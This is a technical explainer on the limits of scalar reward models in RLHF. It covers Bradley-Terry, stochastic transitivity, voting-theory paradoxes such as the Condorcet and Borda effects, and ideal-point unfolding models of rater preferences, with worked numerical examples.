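# Modelling human comparisons that a single reward score cannot summarize

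## How comparisons become a single reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of responses. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices so that it gives every response a score, and then train the language model to write responses that get high scores.

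The middle step turns comparisons into scores, but no set of scores can reproduce some patterns of comparison. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The preference between two responses may shift when a third is added. Two raters may also interpret two responses the same way but rank them in opposite orders, because one cares most about accuracy and the other about tone. Psychologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have built alternatives to the single score, including models that place raters and responses in a shared space and models that score pairs of responses.

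### The training pipeline

The pipeline took its familiar form in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. Raters then ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. OpenAI fitted a 6-billion-parameter reward model to these pairs, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already applied much the same steps to summaries of Reddit posts.

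The last step includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, training maximizes the average over prompts x and responses y of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the language model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, π_ref is the model before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because the score is in the exponent, small differences in score can change the probabilities a lot.

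### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The most common one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B, or preference score, is the difference between the two rewards. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, though Zermelo had proposed it in 1929, as Cattelan (2012) notes in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. Thurstone's 1927 model has the same structure but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The formula also has a psychological interpretation, in which the rater perceives the value of each response with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution,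 the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the observed choices likely. For each comparison the training loss is

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

and the developer minimizes its average. A two-point lead for the chosen response costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a two-point deficit costs 2.13. Only differences count. Adding five points to every score leaves the loss where it was, so OpenAI had to fix the zero by hand, and shifted the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

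Preference scores are differences, so they add up along a chain. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time. The odds are 2.7 to 1, and the preference score is almost exactly 1. If B also beats C 73% of the time, A must lie two points above C, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability σ(2), or 88%. This is a strong assumption, because once the first two win rates are fixed, the model has no free parameter that would let it predict a different rate for A against C.

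If raters choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can match all three pairs. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C, all of which are wrong. Training then divides the scores by β and exponentiates them. With β at 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^10, or about 22,000, even though raters chose the other response 27% of the time.

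Newer training methods often keep the same assumption. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the language model to define a response's score as β times the log of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It then puts the difference between two responses' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists Bradley-Terry as the preference model for PPO-based training, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model.

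### Stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It assumes fixed preferences, but human choices are partly random, so researchers use probabilistic versions of the rule. Each version applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The versions differ in how often A must then beat C.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives exact definitions and an example from a snack food experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61%.

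| Condition | Requirement for A against C | Applied to KitKat against Fruit Snacks (observed: 61%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | At least 50%: holds |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | Above the smaller of the other two probabilities, or all three equal | Above 58%: holds |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two | At least 84%: fails |
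| Bradley-Terry | Log-odds equal to the sum of the other two | 88%: fails |

Strong stochastic transitivity implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form. Bradley-Terry implies the strong form, because the sum of two non-negative preference scores is at least as large as either score. The weak form requires only that the majority choices form a ranking, possibly with ties.

Data can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and still miss the 88% (see the last two rows of the table). One score per response is then enough, but it needs a curve other than the logistic. According to Si's paper, when researchers have probabilities for every pair, the strong form holds exactly when there is a single scale on which a response's chance of winning rises with its own value and falls with its rival's. A clear failure of the strong form therefore rules out every model of that type, whatever curve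 it uses.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the strong form of stochastic transitivity allows accurate estimates of the choice probabilities, while the moderate and weak forms, taken alone, do not allow meaningful estimates. A replacement for the scalar model that assumes only one of these weaker forms therefore needs some other structure to make estimation possible.

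### Four situations that look alike in the data

A reward model can fit a set of comparisons badly for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. People often call the comparisons "intransitive" whatever the reason.

Some inconsistency is plain noise, since a rater who sees the same pair twice may choose differently the second time. Tversky (1969), quoted by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, took this as a reason to define preference by probabilities. Bradley-Terry can account for such noise, but the raw data will still contain cycles. If a rater follows the model exactly, with the probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88% from above, and judges each pair once, the three choices will form a cycle about 13% of the time. With three equally good responses, the figure is 25%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that apparent cycles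 are a product of the noise under any model that gives each response a fixed value plus independent, identically distributed noise. A count of cycles among single judgements is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Researchers need repeated choices and a statistical test, such as the one in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026).

**One rater's cycle.** Here the circle survives repetition. Imagine three responses with these marks on three criteria:

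| Response | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A rater who picks whichever response wins on more criteria will always choose A over B (accuracy and brevity), B over C (accuracy and tone), and C over A (tone and brevity), so more data will not remove the cycle. People with such cyclic, or intransitive, preferences are harder to identify than this example suggests. In one set of laboratory choices between lotteries, an index had marked 18 of 30 participants as intransitive, but Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, found support for models that allow intransitivity in only 7. The way developers collect data can also hide a cycle, because a rater who ranks nine responses in a list, as OpenAI's raters might, cannot record one.

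**A cycle in the pooled majority.** Now give the same three responses to three groups of equal size. One group cares only about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares only about tone and ranks them B, C, A. The last cares only about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Every rater is perfectly consistent. Yet two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Zeng and colleagues use a version of it to show why pooled preference data may break the Bradley-Terry assumption. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses identical scores and predicts 50% throughout. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that raters had no preference, when every one of them had a firm one. (How often such cycles should arise is a question for theorems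 about how opinions spread.)

Disagreement between people can make a single reward score fit their comparisons less well, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Si shows that a population of people with consistent preferences can reproduce the snack figures: 58% rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% rank them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. Strong stochastic transitivity fails in this population even though nobody makes an error or finds a comparison hard.

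How people judge a response can depend on the response it is paired with, the other options on the screen or the wording of the question. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert gives this dependence on context and framing as one reason the axioms behind a single utility scale do not hold for preference data. A scalar reward model scores one response to one prompt at a time, so the competing response cannot affect the score.

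Difficulty of comparison is a mild case of what a single reward score cannot summarize. Si gives the example of a professor buying a laptop. She can easily compare two machines that differ only in colour, but if they differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage, her choice will be more random even if one is clearly better for her. A standard model divides the difference in value between two options by how hard that pair is to compare. This weakens preferences but never reverses them, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity but not the weak form.

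Pooled percentages sometimes distinguish difficulty from disagreement. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, the explanation could be that A and C are hard to compare. Si proves that no mixture of raters who each follow a single scale could produce these figures. Disagreement can easily produce the Condorcet figures, which difficulty cannot explain. Many data, including the snack figures, fit either account. In both of the experiments that Si reanalysed, on snacks and on image similarity, disagreement alone explained the failures of strong transitivity well.

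A single agreement rate doesn't show whether raters made mistakes or had different preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate would arise if every rater independently picked the better response 84% of the time, or if 84% of raters always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other. Mistakes are unlikely to explain all disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), raters disagreed about the better response in roughly 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, after the researchers had set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

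### What a single score handles without trouble

Critics of scalar reward models sometimes hold two further features of human judgement against them, and neither is a real difficulty.

The best kind of response depends on the prompt. Raters prefer "Paris." to a paragraph of history when the prompt asks for a one-word answer, but prefer the paragraph when it asks for background. The score r(x, y) takes the prompt x as an input, so the same response can score high for one prompt and low for another. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links one prompt's responses to another's. The comparisons therefore cannot set a common zero point for scores across prompts. Cattelan makes the same point about two studies of beverages. Unless the studies share a drink, paired comparisons cannot relate the drinks in one to those in the other.

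The other is that raters judge by several criteria at once. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model compresses into one number. The compression loses information, but with fixed weights it cannot produce a cycle. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5, tone 0.3 and brevity 0.2, the responses in the table above score 2.2, 2.1 and 1.7, which ranks them A, B, C. Other weights may change the order, but A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A always sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive, as a cycle would require. The same holds for any fixed formula that computes one number from each response separately. Scoring several criteria does not by itself remove this limit, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes that systems such as ArmoRM, which does so, still assume transitivity.

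The cycles in the example arise because this condition fails. Each of the three groups has fixed weights, but no single set of weights produces all three groups' rankings. The rater who counts wins looks at both responses together and ignores the size of each difference, so their choices do not come from a sum.

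## Mathematical results on what one score can represent

### When scores can match every majority

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle of majority preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there is no cycle, some set of scores matches the direction of every majority. The *Annals of Statistics* has accepted the paper.

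In their set-up, m raters each rank the same n responses. A set of scores captures the raters' preferences if A scores higher than B whenever more than half of the raters prefer A to B. This test is lenient because a 51% majority and a 99% majority may produce the same gap in score, and no particular curve has to link scores to choices. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

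The proof uses a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every pair. Whichever way the arrows point, some path along them visits every response exactly once. If there are no cycles, each response on this path beats all the later ones, so scores that decrease along the path match every majority. Cycles can be ruled out by checking responses three at a time, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

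This condition is weak stochastic transitivity. Comparisons can therefore satisfy it even when Bradley-Terry gives the wrong probabilities and sometimes, as shown below, the wrong order.

### How often cycles arise

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. The simplest version assumes that each rater picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle. If a longer list of responses is divided into separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. The chance of a cycle somewhere in the list is therefore at least 16% for 9 responses, 44% for 30 and 99.7% for 300.

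Real raters do not rank at random, so the main theorem uses the Luce model, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each response has a positive weight. A rater chooses a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If every weight lies between a and b, then for three raters, or for five or more,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − exp( −(a²/6b²)^m · (n − 2)/3 )

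The bound for four raters has a similar form. In each case, the probability approaches 1 as n grows with the number of raters fixed. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training cannot fully capture human preferences.

The Luce model itself weakens that conclusion. Their own proof treats a ranking as a race in which each response gets a random finishing time, from an exponential distribution whose rate is the response's weight. The chance that response i finishes ahead of response j is then

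λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j) = σ( log λ_i − log λ_j )

where λ_i is the weight of response i. This is exactly Bradley-Terry, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. In the population from which the theorem draws its raters, a scalar reward model fits every pair perfectly, and the majorities contain no cycle unless scores tie.

The cycles therefore come from sampling a small panel. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1. In the population, 60% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C. Three raters from this population have a 1 in 30 chance of producing a cycle. With 101 raters, the chance is below 1 in 1,000. In the theorem, a cycle becomes nearly certain as responses are added within a fixed range of weights while the panel stays the same size. More and more pairs are then nearly tied, so chance variation in the votes eventually produces a cycle.

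The bound depends heavily on the number of raters. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of a cycle once three raters have ranked about 124,000 responses. With eleven raters, the guarantee requires more than 10^16 responses. The bound is loose, so cycles may well appear much sooner, but developers usually collect only a few responses per prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theorem and practice.

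For a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, the chance of a cycle falls towards zero as the pool of raters grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) misdescribes the theorem as showing that cycles become certain. If the weights are equal, every pair is tied in the population and a larger panel cannot reveal a majority preference, but the chance of a cycle among three responses still rises only from 5.6% with three raters towards about 8.8%.

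How much these cycles matter depends on whom the raters represent. If three people are the whole group that a language model has to serve, a cycle in their votes is a real feature of the group's preferences. If they are a sample from a million users who fit the Luce model, the cycle is sampling noise, and a developer should want scores that are unaffected by it.

A cycle that persists however many raters are sampled requires a different population, such as the three groups that care only about accuracy, tone or brevity. To estimate roughly how common such populations could be, Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. This figure has no sampling error, but it depends on the assumption that every mixture of raters' rankings is equally likely.

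### What Bradley-Terry does with a cycle

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set the slope of the loss to zero to derive a condition that the best Bradley-Terry scores must meet. If raters compare every pair equally often, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate. In the cycle formed by the accuracy, tone and brevity groups, where each majority is two thirds, the best scores are therefore all equal.

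In the cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, for an average of one half. Only equal scores satisfy the condition. They predict 50% for every pair, which gives an average log loss of log 2, or 0.693. A model that could give each pair its own probability would predict two thirds and have a loss of 0.637. Although the losses are close, the second model picks the more popular response in every pair and is right 67% of the time, while the scalar model does no better than chance. With equal scores, the final step of RLHF also does not change the relative probabilities of the three responses.

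An uneven cycle can do more damage. Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses B, C, A, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 20% rank them A, B, C:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 43% |
| B against C | 60% | 43% |
| C against A | 80% | 63% |

The fitted scores rank the responses C, B, A, which contradicts two of the three majorities. Any ranking has to contradict at least one majority in a cycle, but C, A, B would have contradicted only one. Bradley-Terry gives C, B, A because its ranking follows average win rates, which are 60% for C, 50% for B and 40% for A.

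### Hidden context and Borda count

Ranking options by their average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by this rule whenever the data contain "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, or the day of the week. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and complete freedom to choose each response's score. The underlying identity is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo.

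The Borda count can override a majority even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank three responses A, B, C, and three raters rank them C, A, B. A gets the highest Borda count, although three of the five raters prefer C to A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same point with favourite colours.

| Response | Votes against each rival | Total | Bradley-Terry score |
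|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 against B, 2 against C | 7 | 1.55 |
| C | 3 against A, 3 against B | 6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0 against A, 2 against C | 2 | 0 |

Three of the five raters put C first, so a majority prefers C to each of the other two options. But A gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer A to C when only 40% do. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A relative to C by about 21.

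The result may be defensible, because A is every rater's first or second choice, while two of the five put C last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and note the usual complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A developer might reasonably want either outcome, but fitting a reward model selects one without anyone having considered the choice.

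The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three who favour C falsely rank A last, reporting C, B, A, then A's total falls to 4, B's rises to 5 and C wins with 6.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the US. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users, because it annoys them, and 20 points to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2 points, but responses that include it lose four comparisons out of five. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues show that collecting two comparisons per rater, instead of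 one, can help identify the types of rater behind the pooled figures.

Bradley-Terry still generally ranks responses by their average value if hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to the value of every response. The variation can be uniform or normal, for example. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because income matters far more for one response than for the other.

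Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case where the hidden context was the raters' instructions. In half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then gave the models pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a chatbot's safety training.

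| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, which the researchers attribute to the model averaging the two instructions. The theorem alone cannot establish that explanation, because a neural network trained on a finite dataset does not meet the theorem's conditions. However, a model that predicted a range of possible scores for each response, and judged the response by the low end of that range, cut the rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%.

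Real reward models also cannot set each response's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward that is linear in fixed features cannot always implement the Borda count. The Borda count never ranks one response below another when every rater prefers the first, but according to Halpern and colleagues, a linear reward can.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

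In the five-rater example, A scores higher than C only because B is in the data. With A and C alone, C would score higher. This violates what voting theorists call "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem uses the term in this sense.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for a different condition, which comes from Luce. When someone chooses from a list, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y must stay the same whatever else is on the list. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to longer lists always satisfies this condition, because it makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to the exponential of its score.

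Xu and colleagues argue that preferences over text cannot satisfy this condition. For example, a chatbot might guess a person's favourite pet in a population where half prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" choose each half the time, so the two have equal scores. If "feline" is added, it has the same score as "cat" because it means the same thing, and the model predicts that each word will get a third of the choices. But dog lovers will still choose "dog", and cat lovers will split between "cat" and "feline", giving 50%, 25% and 25%. The problem is general because almost any response has near-equivalents.

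The ratio in this example changes because the population contains two kinds of people, even though each person's preference between dogs and cats stays the same. A violation of Luce's condition in pooled choices is therefore not evidence that context affects any single rater's preferences.

The failure can reverse a reward model's ranking. Xu and colleagues used short GPT-3.5 answers and more informative GPT-4 answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and considered a population in which a large majority prefers the GPT-4 style. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher when each query contained one answer of each kind, but it scored GPT-3.5's higher when each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4.

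The reversal happens because the three detailed answers split the choices of people who want detail. If 70% of people want detail, each detailed answer gets about 23% of the choices and the short answer gets 30%, so the model scores the short answer highest. With three interchangeable detailed answers, this happens whenever more than a quarter of people prefer the short one.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced when raters compare only two responses at a time. Raters split evenly on each pair among "dog", "cat" and "feline", so equal scores fit all three pairs exactly. Splitting a full ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also avoids the flaw, because a dog lover ranks "dog" above "cat" whether or not "feline" is on the list. The argument applies mainly to fitting the same scores to choices from longer lists.

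Near-duplicates can still distort scores derived from pairwise comparisons, through their effect on the Borda count. In the five-rater example, every rater places B immediately after A, and B could easily be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of A. Adding B to the data lifts A above C. Language models produce many such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though a developer must first decide how to measure closeness.

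### Why scalar training can succeed anyway

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF works well despite breaking many rules of voting theory because developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair. If exactly one rater judges each pair, every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is its number of wins. A response that beats all n − 1 others has the most wins, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first. If the recorded choices form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking.

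However, the "majority" in this theorem is just one rater's judgement on each pair. Suppose one of the same five raters, picked at random each time, judges each pair. The recorded choices then put C first only 36% of the time, although C is the group's majority winner. They put A first 40% of the time and form a cycle the other 24%. The reward model therefore matches choices that may not reflect the group's preferences. One network also learns from thousands of prompts. If similar choices recur across them, the single judgements probably add up to something like pooled win rates, so the model again ranks responses by Borda count.

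Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. They suggest that developers who collect several judgements per pair replace them with one label for the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Bradley-Terry then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the five-rater example, C wins two contests, A one and B none, so C comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to a majority vote. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, and three responses whose majority preferences form a cycle still get equal scores.

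A language model can give different answers on different occasions, so picking the right winner may also be the wrong goal for it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, the model could give that response 60% of the time. They prove that a model can match every pair in this way exactly when the preferences fit Bradley-Terry. In the two-thirds cycle, A would have to be twice as likely as B, B twice as likely as C, and C twice as likely as A, so A would have to be eight times as likely as itself.

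## Ideal-point and unfolding models and the choices they can represent

No single set of scores can match the cycle formed by the accuracy, tone and brevity groups, because it has to represent three kinds of rater. An ideal-point model gives each rater and each response a position, and assumes that a rater prefers whichever response is nearer. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced this idea in 1950, with people and items on a single line.

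### Coombs's line

Response length is one example. Some raters like short responses and others like long ones, and each dislikes responses shorter or longer than their ideal. Suppose responses A, B, C and D are 50, 150, 300 and 600 words long. Their lengths differ from a 200-word ideal by 150, 50, 100 and 400 words, so a rater with that ideal ranks them B, C, A, D.

A rater's preference between two responses switches at the midpoint of their lengths. Four responses have six midpoints, which divide the line into seven stretches:

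| Rater's ideal length in words | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | A, B, C, D |
| 100 to 175 | B, A, C, D |
| 175 to 225 | B, C, A, D |
| 225 to 325 | C, B, A, D |
| 325 to 375 | C, B, D, A |
| 375 to 450 | C, D, B, A |
| Over 450 | D, C, B, A |

The other 17 of the 24 possible rankings cannot occur. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) explains that, in general, m responses on a line allow 1 + m(m − 1)/2 rankings. For nine responses, that is 37 rankings out of 362,880, so real data can easily contradict the model. A vector model, in which each rater has a fixed weight for every dimension, allows only two rankings on a line, longest first and shortest first.

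Coombs, as quoted in Busing's *Advances in multidimensional unfolding* (2010), pictured a line of responses with a hinge at the rater's ideal point. Folding the left side of the line onto the right puts the responses in the rater's order of preference. A researcher has only these folded lines, one ranking per rater, and tries to recover the original line, hence the name "unfolding".

Rankings also give some information about distances. If any rater gives the ranking C, B, A, D, the midpoint of B and C must lie to the left of the midpoint of A and D, so the gap between A and B must be smaller than the gap between C and D. If the gap between A and B were larger, the ranking B, C, D, A would appear instead.

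### Several dimensions

Bennett and Hays extended the model to several dimensions in 1960, using preferences for hobbies. Each hobby had a position on several attributes, and each person had an ideal level of each attribute. In a plane, the perpendicular bisector of the segment from A to B separates the raters who prefer A from those who prefer B. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) uses the same construction in any number of dimensions.

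Adding dimensions to an ideal-point model lets it fit more rankings but makes it less informative. Kamiya and colleagues note that with m − 1 dimensions, the model can produce every possible ranking of m responses. A three-dimensional model can therefore fit any set of rankings of four responses to one prompt. It makes testable predictions only if raters' ideal points carry over from one prompt to another.

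Coombs's raters always choose the nearer response. To allow for errors, Chen, Ying and Zhang (2020), in *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization*, suggest making the choice probability depend on the difference between two squared distances. With a logistic curve, this becomes

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( ‖θ − b‖² − ‖θ − a‖² )

Here θ is the rater's ideal point, a and b are the positions of the two responses, and ‖θ − a‖² is the squared distance between θ and a. Schönemann and Wang (1972) had already combined Bradley-Terry with unfolding in *An Individual Difference Model for the Multidimensional Analysis of Preference Data*, and they saw it as an advantage that data could prove their model wrong. PAL, a recent reward model, applies the ideal-point approach to language models.

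For the rater whose ideal is 200 words, the squared distances are 2.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 1 for C, with length measured in hundreds of words. The rater's preference score for B over C is then 0.75, so the rater chooses B 68% of the time. The score is 1.25 for C over A and 2 for B over A, so the rater chooses C over A 78% of the time and B over A 88% of the time.

### One rater still has a single score

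The scores of 0.75 and 1.25 add up to 2, exactly as Bradley-Terry requires. This happens for every rater with a fixed ideal point, because the model gives each response y a score of its own:

s(y) = −‖θ − y‖²

The preference score for A over B is s(A) − s(B), so the rater's preferences cannot form a cycle. With the logistic curve, the rater follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Using another curve would change the probabilities, and using another measure of distance would change the scores, but neither would allow a cycle.

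Ideal points, in any number of dimensions, therefore cannot describe the rater who picks whichever response wins on more criteria.

A scalar reward model can also represent a preference for medium-length answers. The score can be any function of the response, so a neural network can learn to give its highest scores to answers of about 200 words. In an ideal-point model, another rater's scores can peak at 600 words instead.

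### The vector model with one more coordinate

Expanding the squares shows how close the ideal-point model is to a vector model:

‖θ − b‖² − ‖θ − a‖² = 2θ·(a − b) − ( ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² )

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The rater's squared length, ‖θ‖², appears in both distances and cancels, leaving a difference between two weighted sums, one for each response. Each sum uses the response's original coordinates plus one more, its squared distance from the origin. The rater's weights are 2θ for the original coordinates and −1 for the extra one.

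In the length example, each response has the coordinates (length, length²), and the rater with the 200-word ideal has weights of 4 and −1. The weighted sums are 1.75 for A, 3.75 for B, 3 for C and −12 for D, so the ranking is again B, C, A, D.

An ideal-point model with K dimensions is a vector model with K + 1 dimensions in which every rater has the same weight on the last coordinate. If that weight could vary between raters, any rater with a positive weight would have a least favourite point instead of an ideal point, and would prefer whichever response was farther from it.

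The vector model is in turn a limiting case of the ideal-point model. Carroll and De Soete show this for versions with random variation in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*. If an ideal point is very far away in some direction, the squared-length term hardly matters, and the rater prefers responses that lie further in that direction. For example, a rater whose ideal length is 10,000 words will always choose the longer of two answers of ordinary length.

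For a developer, the choice between the two models depends mostly on how many dimensions each needs. A reward model that already gives each rater separate weights on learned features needs only one more feature to reproduce ideal points, and a large network may learn that feature without being designed to. The ideal-point model needs fewer dimensions when raters prefer intermediate amounts of something.

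### A pooled cycle on a circle

Although no single rater can have a cycle, a group can. Suppose one dimension is length and another is formality, and place three responses on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. A is at 0 degrees, so it is long and of average formality. B, at 120 degrees, is fairly short and formal, and C, at 240 degrees, is fairly short and casual. Three raters have ideal points on the same circle, at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. Their squared distances from the responses are:

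| Rater | A (0°) | B (120°) | C (240°) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.27 | 2.00 | 3.73 | A, B, C |
| 150° | 3.73 | 0.27 | 2.00 | B, C, A |
| 270° | 2.00 | 3.73 | 0.27 | C, A, B |

These are the rankings of the accuracy, tone and brevity groups, and they produce the same cycle of two-thirds majorities. Here, a model with two dimensions and no errors generates them.

If the raters choose according to the logistic formula instead, each majority falls from 67% to 58% but the cycle remains. A scalar reward model again predicts individual choices no better than chance. A model that scores pairs without information about the rater can follow the majorities and be right 58% of the time. A model that is also given each rater's ideal point is right 89% of the time. When a cycle comes from disagreement between raters, information about the rater therefore improves accuracy far more than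 the ability to represent the cycle.

A two-dimensional vector model makes identical predictions in this example, because all three responses are equally far from the origin and their squared lengths cancel. The example therefore doesn't depend on distances. The cycle does require raters who differ in more than one direction.

Averaging the raters' scores does not help either. The average of −‖θ − y‖² over a group equals −‖θ̄ − y‖² minus a constant, where θ̄ is the group's mean ideal point, so the average ranks responses as a single rater at θ̄ would. On the circle, θ̄ is the centre, which is equally far from all three responses, so they tie.

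### Why a line rules these cycles out

Preferences on a line are "single-peaked" if each rater's liking rises up to some point and falls after it. The raters in Coombs's unfolding model have single-peaked preferences, and so does a rater who minds extra words more than missing ones.

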